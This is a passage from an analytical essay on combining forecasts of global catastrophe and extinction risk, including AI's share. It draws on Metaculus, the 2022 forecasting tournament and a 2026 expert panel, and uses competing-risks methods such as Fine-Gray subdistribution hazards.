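Some of these movements may come from new forecasters joining rather than from new evidence. The AI share question had 368 forecasters in autumn 2024 and 468 in June 2026. The combined forecast is a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, so newcomers with different views can move it without earlier forecasters changing their minds.

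Different people also answer different questions. The question on total risk had 413 forecasters in October 2025, compared with 272 for nuclear war's share and 222 for biotechnology's. Only 77 had forecast the share of natural pandemics, and 33 had answered Besiroglu's question on "other risks", which supplies 30% of the near-extinction risk in the first table. Their answers don't have to be consistent. Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that even when the site groups questions with mutually exclusive outcomes on one page, it does not force the medians to add up to 100%.

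Multiplying two medians causes another problem, because forecasters disagree widely about both the total risk and AI's share of it. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts ran from 10% to 67% for AI's share in March 2025, and from 10% to 60% for the total in August. If forecasters who give a higher total also tend to give AI a larger share, the product understates their average probability of an AI catastrophe. For example, if one forecaster answers 10% to both questions and another answers 60% for the total and 65% for AI's share, their probabilities of an AI catastrophe are 1% and 39%, which average 20%. Multiplying their average answers gives 13%.

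Forecasters have little incentive to answer carefully. Metaculus uses a logarithmic scoring rule, and its *Scores FAQ* shows that people get the best average score by stating what they really believe. But Metaculus does not score a conditional question if the condition is never met, so nobody will receive a score for AI's share if the century passes without a global catastrophe. Question series also carry no prizes or medals.

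On Metaculus' separate question about human extinction before 2100, one user joked that the best strategy is to enter the lowest possible probability, since nobody will care about the outcome after extinction. Another replied that this is a poor reason to distort a forecast, because by 2100 almost all current forecasters will be dead or no longer care about the points, or Metaculus will no longer exist. The reply is convincing, but for the same reasons forecasters have little to gain from accuracy, both on this question and in the Ragnarök series.

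For a forecaster who does care about points, AI's share has its own bias, which is downward. If nobody keeps score after a near-extinction, only the milder catastrophes count, and AI causes a smaller share of those. With the figures in the first table, and the shares reduced to add up to 100%, a forecaster who believes AI's share is 22% would maximise the expected score by entering about 18%.

For the extinction question, *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, an essay on the unreliability of such forecasts, gives 0.3% and argues that this seems to contradict the Ragnarök series. The two are not strictly inconsistent, because a 95% fall in population would leave about 400 million people alive. But 0.3% is only about a twentieth of the near-extinction risk in the first table. Either forecasters are very confident that the survivors would recover, or people with different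 views answer the two sets of questions.

### First and repeated catastrophes

More than one global catastrophe could happen. For example, a nuclear war could kill 15% of humanity in 2040, and an AI system could kill 12% of the survivors in 2070. The titles in the series refer to "a global catastrophe" rather than the first one, so a forecaster could reasonably answer yes for both nuclear war and AI in that case. The two shares would then overlap, and the shares could add up to more than 100% without error.

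The possible overlap is large enough to explain the 112% in the first table. Suppose that catastrophes strike independently at constant rates and that the probability of at least one by 2100 is 35%. If each cause's chance of producing the first catastrophe is proportional to its share in the table, the probabilities that each cause strikes at least once, given that some catastrophe occurs, add up to about 118%. The 112% could therefore come from consistent forecasters, or from separate groups whose errors happen to produce a similar sum.

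Competing-risks methods require the cause of the first catastrophe, because causes are mutually exclusive only for the first one. If the 25% for AI means the chance that AI causes at least one catastrophe, AI's probability is 25% of 35%, or 8.75%. This corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.092, and the total of 35% corresponds to 0.431. AI's share of first catastrophes is then 21%, and its cumulative incidence is 7.4%.

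This correction would be unnecessary if the questions asked what will cause the first catastrophe before 2100. Estimates of existential catastrophe, such as those in Ord's table, don't need it because, by definition, humanity does not recover from one such catastrophe and face another.

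## The 2022 forecasting tournament: a separate hazard for each cause

Metaculus forecasters estimate AI's share of the risk and multiply it by the total. A forecaster can instead estimate each cause's probability directly. If the estimates cover several dates, a reader can work out how quickly each hazard rises or falls. A forecaster can then revise one hazard in response to new evidence without changing the others.

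The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced estimates of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute, an organisation that studies how to improve predictions, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in fields related to existential risk.

### How the tournament worked

Participants went through four stages, working in teams to improve their forecasts and the written arguments behind them. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' medians for three dates. A catastrophe again means the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

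| Superforecasters' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | 0.50% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from any cause | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by then.

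The experts were more worried, especially about AI. The AI experts' medians for 2100 were 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's totals as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Dividing the AI figures by these totals suggests that AI accounts for 60% of the catastrophe risk and 50% of the extinction risk, but the AI figures come from about 30 AI specialists and the totals from experts in every field.

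Forecasters can't be rewarded after the fact for correctly predicting human extinction, so for dates after 2030 the institute used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more if they were right. *Improving judgments of existential risk* argues for this method. Reciprocal scoring gives people a reason to think carefully about questions that won't resolve in their lifetimes, but it directly rewards them for knowing other people's opinions rather than the risk itself.

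Participants with better reciprocal scores gave lower risks. The median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% among AI experts in the top fifth, against 3% among all AI experts, although the top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar points out that superforecasters are a small community who have often discussed forecasts with one another, so their advantage may not mean that they judge risk better.

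Four months of discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to a passage from the full report that a reader quotes in the discussion of the institute's announcement. The effective altruism movement takes existential risk from AI seriously, so this overlap probably raised the experts' figures for AI.

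Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the figures reflect their views before its release.

### How the near-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* compares the forecasts with the outcomes, and the largest surprises were in AI.

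Three of the AI questions were about scores on standard tests of language models, and a fourth was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, an outcome that superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6% likely.

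The participants underestimated progress in AI, but not technological progress in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also expected far more direct removal of carbon dioxide from the air than took place.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple forecast of no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-run risk. The experts' better results on AI progress are therefore only weak evidence for preferring their estimate of 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

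They do matter for the timing of the hazard. A superforecaster who put the risk from AI by 2030 at only 0.01% because advanced AI seemed decades away should now move some of the risk to earlier years. Doing that requires a hazard for each period.

### From three dates to a hazard

Treat the medians as cumulative incidences and assume that each hazard is constant within a period. The hazard of cause k between dates a and b is then

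h_k = [F_k(b) − F_k(a)] / [(b − a) × S̄]

The numerator is the probability that cause k strikes first during the period. In the denominator, b − a is the length of the period in years, and S̄ is the probability that no catastrophe has happened yet, averaged over those years.

For an AI catastrophe between 2031 and 2050, the numerator is 0.73% − 0.01% = 0.72%. The probability of no catastrophe falls from 99.15% to 96.15% over the period and averages about 97.6%. The hazard is therefore 0.72% / (20 × 0.976), or 0.037% a year. The same calculation for the other causes and periods gives:

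| Catastrophe hazard per year | 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.0013% | 0.037% | 0.030% |
| Nuclear war | 0.063% | 0.068% | 0.046% |
| All other causes | 0.043% | 0.049% | 0.035% |
| Total | 0.107% | 0.154% | 0.111% |
| AI's part of the hazard | 1% | 24% | 27% |

The row for all other causes is the total minus the figures for AI and nuclear war. Some forecasters may have counted second catastrophes as well as first ones, but this would change the figures little because the total is only 9%.

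The AI hazard rises almost thirtyfold after 2030, while the nuclear hazard hardly changes. The superforecasters evidently thought that dangerous AI did not exist yet and might arrive before 2050. After 2050 the AI hazard is slightly lower, perhaps because some of them expected humanity to be safer once it had lived with advanced AI for a while.

AI's extinction hazard, by contrast, rises nearly fivefold, from about 0.0015% a year in 2031–2050 to 0.007% a year after that. Two-thirds of the AI catastrophe risk and over nine-tenths of the AI extinction risk fall after 2050.

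### AI's share at different dates

Because AI's hazard starts near zero, its share of the total depends on the end date:

| AI's share of the total | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 1% | 19% | 24% |
| Extinction | 1% | 10% | 38% |

Even the 38% is an average over the whole period. AI accounts for half of the extinction risk that falls between 2051 and 2100.

Applying AI's share of the total risk for one date to another date can badly distort the estimate. Suppose a forecaster doubles their estimate of the total risk of extinction by 2050, from 0.3% to 0.6%, and wants to rescale the AI figure in proportion. The share for 2050 gives 0.06%, while the better-known share for 2100 gives 0.23%, nearly four times as much.

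If an AI catastrophe happens this century, its median date is after 2050 in the tournament figures and in the 2030s on Metaculus. A rise in the risk expected for the 2030s would therefore come mostly from AI for a typical Metaculus forecaster and mostly from other causes for a typical superforecaster in 2022.

### The residual

The institute asked for the total separately instead of adding up the answers for each cause. The listed causes do not account for all of it:

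| Superforecasters' medians for 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a fraction of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% | 0.7% |
| Other natural hazards | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| Sum of listed causes | 7.98% | 0.47% | 6% |
| Separately estimated total | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| Residual | 1.07% | 0.53% | 50% |

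The pathogen figures come from a survey after the tournament, because the institute's funders worried that discussing the questions might spread dangerous information.

The residual is 12% of the total for catastrophe and 53% for extinction, where it exceeds all the listed causes combined. AI's share of extinction risk is 38% if the residual counts as a competing hazard and 81% if it is excluded. How a forecaster treats the residual therefore matters more than most revisions of the total would.

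Some of the residual must come from causes that the questions left out, such as climate change, nanotechnology and dangers nobody has thought of. But these can hardly explain all of it, because then half of the catastrophes from unlisted causes would end in extinction, compared with 18% for AI and 2% for nuclear war. A few exotic dangers might be that lethal, but climate change or a famine would not be.

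The medians for each cause also need not add up to the median total, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three forecasters each put the total at 1% and assign none of it to unlisted causes. Each assigns 0.9 percentage points to one cause and 0.05 to each of the other two, but the first assigns the 0.9 to AI, the second to nuclear war, and the third to pandemics. The median for each cause is then 0.05%, so the medians add up to 0.15%, while the median total is 1%.

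Tournament participants who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for pathogens and nuclear weapons. This makes the problem smaller, because the medians would add up exactly if participants ranked in the same order on every cause. The correlation was not perfect, so disagreement about causes could still explain part of the residual. Measuring how much would require subtracting each participant's separate estimates from their own total.

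The answer format may also affect the estimates. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that members of the public gave extinction estimates six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds rather than percentages. An employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the format probably affected tournament participants less. But a much weaker effect could still matter, since the whole residual is only half a percentage point and 1% is a natural answer for someone who wants to call a risk small.

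### Why people judge a whole and its parts differently

The best-known psychological research predicts a discrepancy in the opposite direction. *Support Theory* (1994) proposes that the probability people assign to an event depends on how it is described. Listing specific ways the event could happen, which psychologists call unpacking, raises that probability. As a result, the probabilities of the parts typically add up to more than the probability of the whole. Ord's rows do add up to more than his total, although rounding can explain that.

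*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) derives the same pattern from random error. Suppose people estimate a probability by recalling examples, and misclassify a fraction d of them. Their average estimate for an event of probability p is then

(1 − 2d)p + d

For a rare event, the error adds roughly d to the estimate. A forecaster who estimates n causes separately makes this error n times, but makes it only once when estimating the total, so the separate estimates add up to (n − 1)d more than the estimate for the total. For example, if four causes each have a true probability of 0.05% and d is 0.1%, the separate estimates average 0.15% and add up to 0.6%, while the estimate for the total averages 0.3%.

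Neither account fits the extinction figures, where the parts add up to less than half of the whole. Researchers have also observed this opposite pattern. *A note on superadditive probability judgment* (Macchi, Osherson and Krantz) describes conditions that produce it, and traces both patterns to differences in the evidence people bring to mind. *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment* (Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues) found that listing typical examples of an event did not change its judged probability, and that listing atypical ones lowered it.

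Something similar may have happened in the tournament. The arguments Hadshar collected against extinction from AI include that killing everyone would be an enormous logistical challenge and that millions of people live in remote places. Forecasters can readily think of these obstacles when a question specifies a cause. They have less to object to when they estimate the risk of extinction from any cause, because they have no particular scenario in mind. If this is right, the residual arises partly because forecasters were sceptical about specific scenarios but did not apply that scepticism to the total.

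The number of categories can also affect the answers. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) reports five studies in which people's probabilities leaned towards an even split across whatever categories the researchers listed. This effect, called partition dependence, was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

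In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated four earlier experiments on this effect with 603 people. One item asked about next week's weather. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day suggests two possibilities, while asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven. People gave lower probabilities with the second wording. Ding and Feldman confirmed the effect in three of the four experiments, though it was mostly weaker. They did not find it for a question about share prices or in a choice between a sure payment and a bet.

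For extinction risk, partition dependence would make AI's share smaller in longer lists. A forecaster might believe that AI's share is 60% but give one-fifth weight to an even split across the list. They would give AI 58% if the list were AI and everything else, but 50% if it had eleven rows, as in Ord's table. The tournament was less exposed to this problem because participants judged each cause in a separate question rather than dividing a fixed total among a list.

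Since nobody knows how much of the residual is real, it is best kept as a separate row among the rival hazards. Spreading it proportionally over the listed causes would raise the estimate for extinction from AI from 0.38% to 0.81%, even though no forecaster had raised their own estimate of that risk.

### Changing one hazard

With a hazard for each cause, a forecaster can revise the estimates in four steps:

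1. Convert the current probabilities into cumulative hazards.
2. Change only the hazards that the new evidence concerns.
3. Add up the hazards to get the new total.
4. Recalculate the cumulative incidence of every cause, including those whose hazards stayed the same.

If the forecaster has already settled on a new total, the second step is to work backwards from it, calculating how much hazard to add and assigning that amount to the causes the evidence concerned.

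In the running example, AI contributes 0.109 to a cumulative hazard of 0.182, and other hazards contribute 0.073. Raising the total probability from 16.7% to 25% raises the cumulative hazard to 0.288, so the forecaster has an extra 0.105 to divide between AI and the other hazards. If all the evidence was about AI, AI's hazard rises to 0.215, which is 74.6% of the new total, and its share of the 25% probability is 18.7%. If none of the evidence was about AI, AI's hazard stays at 0.109, which is 38% of the new total, and its share of the probability is 9.5%.

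| Part of the added hazard that comes from AI | AI | Rival hazards | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 15.5% | 38% |
| Half | 14.1% | 10.9% | 56% |
| Three-fifths | 15.0% | 10.0% | 60% |
| All | 18.7% | 6.3% | 75% |

The third row uses proportional rescaling, the special case in which AI accounts for the same fraction of the added hazard as of the original hazard.

In the first row, AI's probability falls from 10% to 9.5% only because rival hazards strike first more often. The size of the fall depends on when the additional rival hazard strikes. AI's probability would be 9.0% if all of that hazard came at the start of the century, ending a tenth of worlds before AI could, and 10% if it all came at the very end. The 9.5% figure is for a hazard spread evenly over the century.

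A reader who sees only AI's probability could mistake this drop for a sign that AI has become less dangerous. It is better to publish AI's hazard too, or at least to say that the rival hazards have risen.

### Evidence that AGI is coming

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that has an equally profound effect on the economy. Under this assumption, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the 78 superforecasters who took part, and from 2% to 6% among AI experts.

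Learning that AGI has arrived changes the estimate of only the AI hazard. An increase from 0.225% to 1% multiplies the superforecasters' AI hazard by about 4.5. Applying the same factor to the main tournament figures, and leaving the other hazards unchanged, raises AI's probability of causing extinction from 0.38% to 1.7%, the total from 1% to 2.3%, and AI's share of the total from 38% to 73%. Scaling all the hazards proportionally to reach the 2.3% total would give AI only 0.87%.

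Usually the news is less definite and only makes AGI by 2070 more likely. Suppose a superforecaster had put that probability at 20%. If the AI risk is 1% when AGI arrives by 2070, an overall AI risk of 0.225% implies a risk of about 0.03% when it doesn't. If they then raise the probability of AGI to 50%, the overall AI risk becomes 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.03%, or about 0.52%. The mathematics result of 2025 could affect a forecast in this way, by changing the expected date of AGI.

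The answers also imply that the superforecasters considered AGI by 2070 unlikely. If the risk is 1% with AGI and 0.225% overall, the probability of AGI by 2070 is at most 22.5%. These figures are medians, so they may not be exactly consistent with each other. Still, anyone who thinks AGI by 2070 is much more likely than 22.5% has a reason to use a higher AI hazard than the tournament's.

Hadshar labels the conditional answers as extinction risk from AI, but the question asked for the probability of human extinction without naming a cause. Participants who read it literally would have included nuclear war and all other causes. If the non-AI causes made up 0.6 percentage points of the 1%, AI's part would be 0.4%, which is less than double the original 0.225%, and the factor of 4.5 would be far too high.

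### Deciding what the evidence was about

The main weakness of this method is that someone has to decide which hazards the evidence concerns. This is fairly easy for a new nuclear weapons treaty but harder for a government's failure to contain an epidemic. That failure is evidence about pandemics, but it may also suggest that governments will handle dangerous AI badly. A forecaster who concludes this should raise both hazard estimates, and the formulas don't determine by how much.

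Participants who expected more danger from AI also expected more from pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that many of them had a general opinion about how fragile civilisation is. Evidence that changed this opinion would change their estimates for several hazards at once, and rescaling might then be a better approximation than assigning the whole change to one hazard.

People who agree that a piece of news is about AI can still disagree about how it should change the risk estimate. The tournament teams argued both that AI might help with AI safety and improve security and that it might acquire new means of killing people, and faster progress could support either argument. In a follow-up study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. A concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical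 group put it at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their beliefs. Asking in advance how each answer would change the estimate makes it harder to choose an interpretation afterwards.

A published total rarely comes with this information. If Ord's total rose to 25% without an explanation, a reader who knew only that no hazard had fallen could say that AI's probability was between about 9% and 19%. That range would be too narrow if some hazards had fallen while others rose. If the rival hazards had disappeared, for example, AI would account for all 25%.

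## The 2026 expert panel: revising AI's probability directly

Many people who publish a probability of existential catastrophe from AI never estimate total existential risk. When something changes in AI, they revise that figure without considering how the change affects their figures for nuclear war or pandemics. Surveys often cover AI risk alone too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to a standard survey question about extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. Nobody can calculate AI's share of total existential risk from these answers, because the question covered no other cause.

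The Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and has surveyed it repeatedly since. In 2026, the panel's members directly estimated the probability of a catastrophe from AI and separately estimated the probability of one from any cause.

### The panel's forecasts

The panel's ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the panel, reports 339 experts. Most of the superforecasters earned the label by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The others had done very well on a public forecasting site.

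The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the two questions. The first was about the probability of a global catastrophe from any source, with the usual threshold of a tenth of humanity dying within five years. The second was about the probability of a catastrophe on that scale "directly caused by AI", a phrase that leaves open how to count a pandemic that someone engineered with AI's help.

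Respondents also gave forecasts conditional on slow or rapid AI progress until 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The forecasts made without either assumption appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
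|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Any catastrophe, no assumption | | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any catastrophe, rapid progress | | | 15% |

Without an assumption about progress, AI's share of the risk by 2100 is about half. That figure is one median divided by another, and the two medians may come from different experts. For the scenarios, the institute avoided this problem by taking the median of the experts' individual ratios, which was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. AI experts in the 2022 tournament had put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 higher, at 12%.

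Experts who gave AI a high share of the risk argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Those who gave it a low share thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own. Both optimists and pessimists expected faster progress to raise the risk, because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

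Panel members disagreed a good deal, which the medians don't show. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in the panel's earlier forecasts to differences between people. In Wave 9 the groups also differed on the probability of a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median was 70% among superforecasters, 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

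AI systems' forecasts also differ from one another. In September 2026 the institute began publishing forecasts from four leading models on a dashboard. Their probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, with a median of 6%. The median for any catastrophe by 2050 was 8.5%, so AI's share was 71%. By 2100 the medians were 12.3% for an AI catastrophe and 19% for any catastrophe, so AI's share was 65%. Both the total risk and AI's share of it are higher in the models' forecasts than in the human experts' forecasts.

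When the experts revised AI's probability directly, it varied by a factor of five between the slow and rapid progress scenarios, while the probability for other hazards barely changed. Without an assumption about progress, AI accounts for 5 of the 10 percentage points of risk by 2100, which leaves 5 for other hazards. Under rapid progress, AI accounts for 10 of the 15 points, which again leaves 5. Under slow progress, the risk from AI is 2% and makes up 30% of the total, which implies a total of nearly 7% and leaves a little under 5 points for other hazards.

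Proportional rescaling would raise AI's probability from 5% to 7.5% when the total rises from 10% to 15%, but the experts' median for AI under rapid progress was 10%. This difference is expected because the scenario changed only AI.

### Fine and Gray's model

Medical researchers also often want to know how a treatment, or a patient's age, changes the probability of dying of one particular cause, such as cancer. Cause-specific hazards do not show this effect directly, because that probability also depends on the hazards of all the other causes.

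Putter and colleagues explain that this complication led the statisticians Jason Fine and Robert Gray to propose a different model in 1999. In *Fine-Gray subdistribution hazard models to simultaneously estimate the absolute risk*, Austin, Steyerberg and Putter (2021) call it the default method for estimating the incidence of an outcome when there are competing risks.

Fine and Gray start from the cumulative incidence. If F(t) is AI's cumulative incidence by time t, its subdistribution hazard is

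λ(t) = −d log(1 − F(t)) / dt

This is the rate at which F grows, divided by 1 − F. Reversing the calculation gives

F(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

The second formula has the same form as the formula for a world with a single cause of death. It includes no rival hazards, so AI's probability depends only on λ.

The panel's medians for AI are enough to calculate λ for each period, without the probability of a catastrophe from any cause. If the medians are cumulative incidences, λ is about 0.07% a year until the end of 2030, 0.09% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.06% after that. They may include some AI catastrophes that follow another catastrophe, but with a total probability of 10% this inflates AI's figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

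To describe the effect of a treatment or a risk factor, Fine and Gray multiply λ by the same number c at every date. The new cumulative incidence is then

F′(t) = 1 − (1 − F(t))^c

Doubling the subdistribution hazard, for example, turns a probability of 5% into 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The probability always rises and falls with λ, but it does not always rise and fall with a cause-specific hazard when the other hazards change too.

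The assumption that c is the same at every date does not fit the panel's forecasts. Assuming rapid progress, rather than making no assumption about progress, multiplies AI's cumulative subdistribution hazard by 3.3 for the period to 2030, 2.5 for the period to 2050 and 2.1 for the period to 2100. The experts evidently think that rapid progress raises the risk most in the near term. A single factor would be wrong for at least two of the three periods, so a forecaster would do better to choose a separate factor for each.

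Revising AI's probability directly also doesn't determine the total. On the institute's dashboard, the four AI models' forecast is 0.47% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 1.1% for any catastrophe. The institute then asked each model to assume that AI capabilities, as measured by a composite index of benchmark scores, would reach the 75th percentile of its own forecast for March 2027. The probability of an AI catastrophe rose by a factor of 1.42, to about 0.67%. If the total stays at 1.1%, AI's share rises from 43% to 61%, but this requires the probability from other hazards to fall by a third, and more capable AI is no reason to expect nuclear war to become less likely. If the other hazards stay at 0.63 percentage points, the total rises to 1.3% and AI's share is 51%.

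### Ended worlds in the denominator

The denominator of the subdistribution hazard, 1 − F, covers every world that AI has not ended. The risk set, which is the group over which statisticians calculate a rate, therefore includes worlds that nuclear war ended decades earlier, even though AI can no longer kill anyone in them.

The same oddity arises with hospital patients. *Trends in COVID-19 hospital outcomes in England before and after vaccine introduction* (2021) applied the model to deaths in hospital, with discharge as the competing event. Patients who had gone home stayed in the risk set for dying in hospital. Bonneville, Beyersmann and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Covariates When Using the Fine–Gray Model*, formalize this by setting the time of the event of interest to infinity for anyone who has already had a competing event. On this view, if a pandemic ends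 the world in 2050, the time of extinction from AI is infinite.

Many people find this unnatural, as Putter and colleagues acknowledge, and *Stepwise Fine and Gray* (2025) calls the subdistribution hazard "uninterpretable" even while building on the model. Putter and colleagues defend it by showing exactly how it relates to the ordinary cause-specific hazard h(t):

λ(t) = r(t) × h(t), where r(t) = S(t) / (1 − F(t))

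S(t) is the probability that the world has survived every cause. The reduction factor, r, is the fraction of the risk set still exposed to AI, and it corrects for the worlds that are not.

In the running example, where AI's probability over a century is 10% and the total is 16.7%, S is 83.3% at the end of the century and 1 − F is 90%. The reduction factor is therefore 0.926, so other hazards have ended 7.4% of the worlds in AI's risk set. With a constant cause-specific hazard of 0.109% a year, AI's subdistribution hazard starts at 0.109% and declines to 0.101%. It declines because surviving worlds make up a smaller share of the risk set by the end of the century, although AI is as dangerous to each of them as it was at the start.

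The ended worlds do not distort the result. The probability that AI strikes in a given year is h × S in one version and λ × (1 − F) in the other. λ has a larger denominator than h, which makes it smaller by the same proportion, so the two products are equal. Putter and colleagues similarly prove that, under certain conditions, a statistician working with real data can use only the patients who are still alive, correct for the reduction factor, and get exactly the same estimate as Fine and Gray's method.

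The defence works for probabilities calculated from the starting date, but not for forecasts updated later, because the subdistribution hazard depends on the risk from rival hazards since the start. Suppose the world has survived the first 50 years of the running example. AI's cause-specific hazard gives a 5.2% probability that AI ends the world in the remaining 50 years. Applying the original subdistribution hazard to those years gives 5.0%, because its denominator still includes worlds that rival hazards have ended, even though the forecaster now knows that ours has survived.

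The error is much larger when the total is higher. If the total for the century is 80%, and AI accounts for 48 points of it, the correct figure after 50 years is 33% and the uncorrected one is 22%. Putter and colleagues point out that the statistician would have to recalculate the reduction factor from every new starting date. Forecasters of extinction always start from a world that has survived so far, so anyone who reuses AI's subdistribution hazard years later needs to make this correction.

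### Revising the running example

Suppose the forecaster in the running example raises the total from 16.7% to 25% for a reason unrelated to AI. It is natural to leave AI at 10% and assign the remaining 15% to the rival hazards. Anyone who leaves AI's subdistribution hazard unchanged makes this same division, usually without knowing it.

If rival hazards end more worlds and AI still ends a tenth of them all, AI must be more dangerous to the worlds that survive long enough to face it. The reduction factor r at the end of the century falls from 0.926 to 0.833. AI's cause-specific hazard is λ/r, so at that date it is 11% higher than before. It is unchanged at the start of the century, and the average increase is about 5%.

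The forecaster has no evidence for that increase. Without it, AI's probability falls to 9.5%, as the cause-specific method showed.

When the evidence is about AI, the forecaster can hold the rivals' probability at 6.7% and assign the rest of the total risk, 18.3%, to AI. AI's subdistribution hazard then rises by a factor of 1.92. The cause-specific method gave 18.7% because it accounts for worlds that AI ends before a rival can. The two hazard methods differ by less than half a percentage point in both cases.

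### Probabilities that exceed 100%

The forecaster above changed one cause directly and gave the remainder to the others. The model breaks down when people apply it to every cause separately. Suppose that AI's probability is 60% and that of all rival hazards is 35%, so that the total is 95%. An AI specialist concludes that AI's subdistribution hazard has doubled, and a second specialist concludes the same about the rivals:

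- AI: 1 − (1 − 0.60)² = 84%
- Rival hazards: 1 − (1 − 0.35)² = 58%

The two new figures add up to 142%, although neither specialist has made an arithmetic mistake and each figure is a possible probability on its own. Doubling both cause-specific hazards instead would raise the total from 95% to 99.75%, with 63% for AI and 36.75% for the other causes.

Austin and colleagues found this failure when they modelled deaths among 9,479 patients admitted to Ontario hospitals with heart attacks between 1999 and 2001. Within five years, 24.1% had died of cardiovascular causes and 11.8% of other causes. The researchers fitted a Fine–Gray model to each kind of death, using 33 characteristics such as age, blood pressure and cancer, and added the two predicted probabilities for each patient. For 4.9% of the patients, the total predicted probability of dying within five years exceeded 100%. When they fitted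 cause-specific hazards to the same data, no patient's total exceeded 100%.

The patients with impossible totals were older than the rest (85 on average, compared with 67) and much sicker. They faced a high risk of both kinds of death. A world with high risks from both AI and engineered pandemics is in the same position.

Austin and colleagues prove that if a characteristic affects both subdistribution hazards, some value of it makes the probabilities add up to more than 100%, so more or better data would not fix the problem. This holds even if the characteristic raises one hazard and lowers the other. In one calculation, each cause has a probability of 45% for the average patient, and a patient one standard deviation above average has subdistribution hazards about 1.65 times as high. The total then exceeds 100% for 38% of patients. If the characteristic instead raises one hazard and lowers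 the other by the same factor, the total exceeds 100% for 4.6% of patients.

The reason is that AI's cumulative incidence already includes the effect of the rival hazards. A claim about how that incidence changes is therefore partly a claim about those hazards, and a second specialist's claim about them must be consistent with it. *Why you should avoid using multiple Fine–Gray models* attributes the impossible totals partly to the fact that at least one of the fitted models must be wrong.

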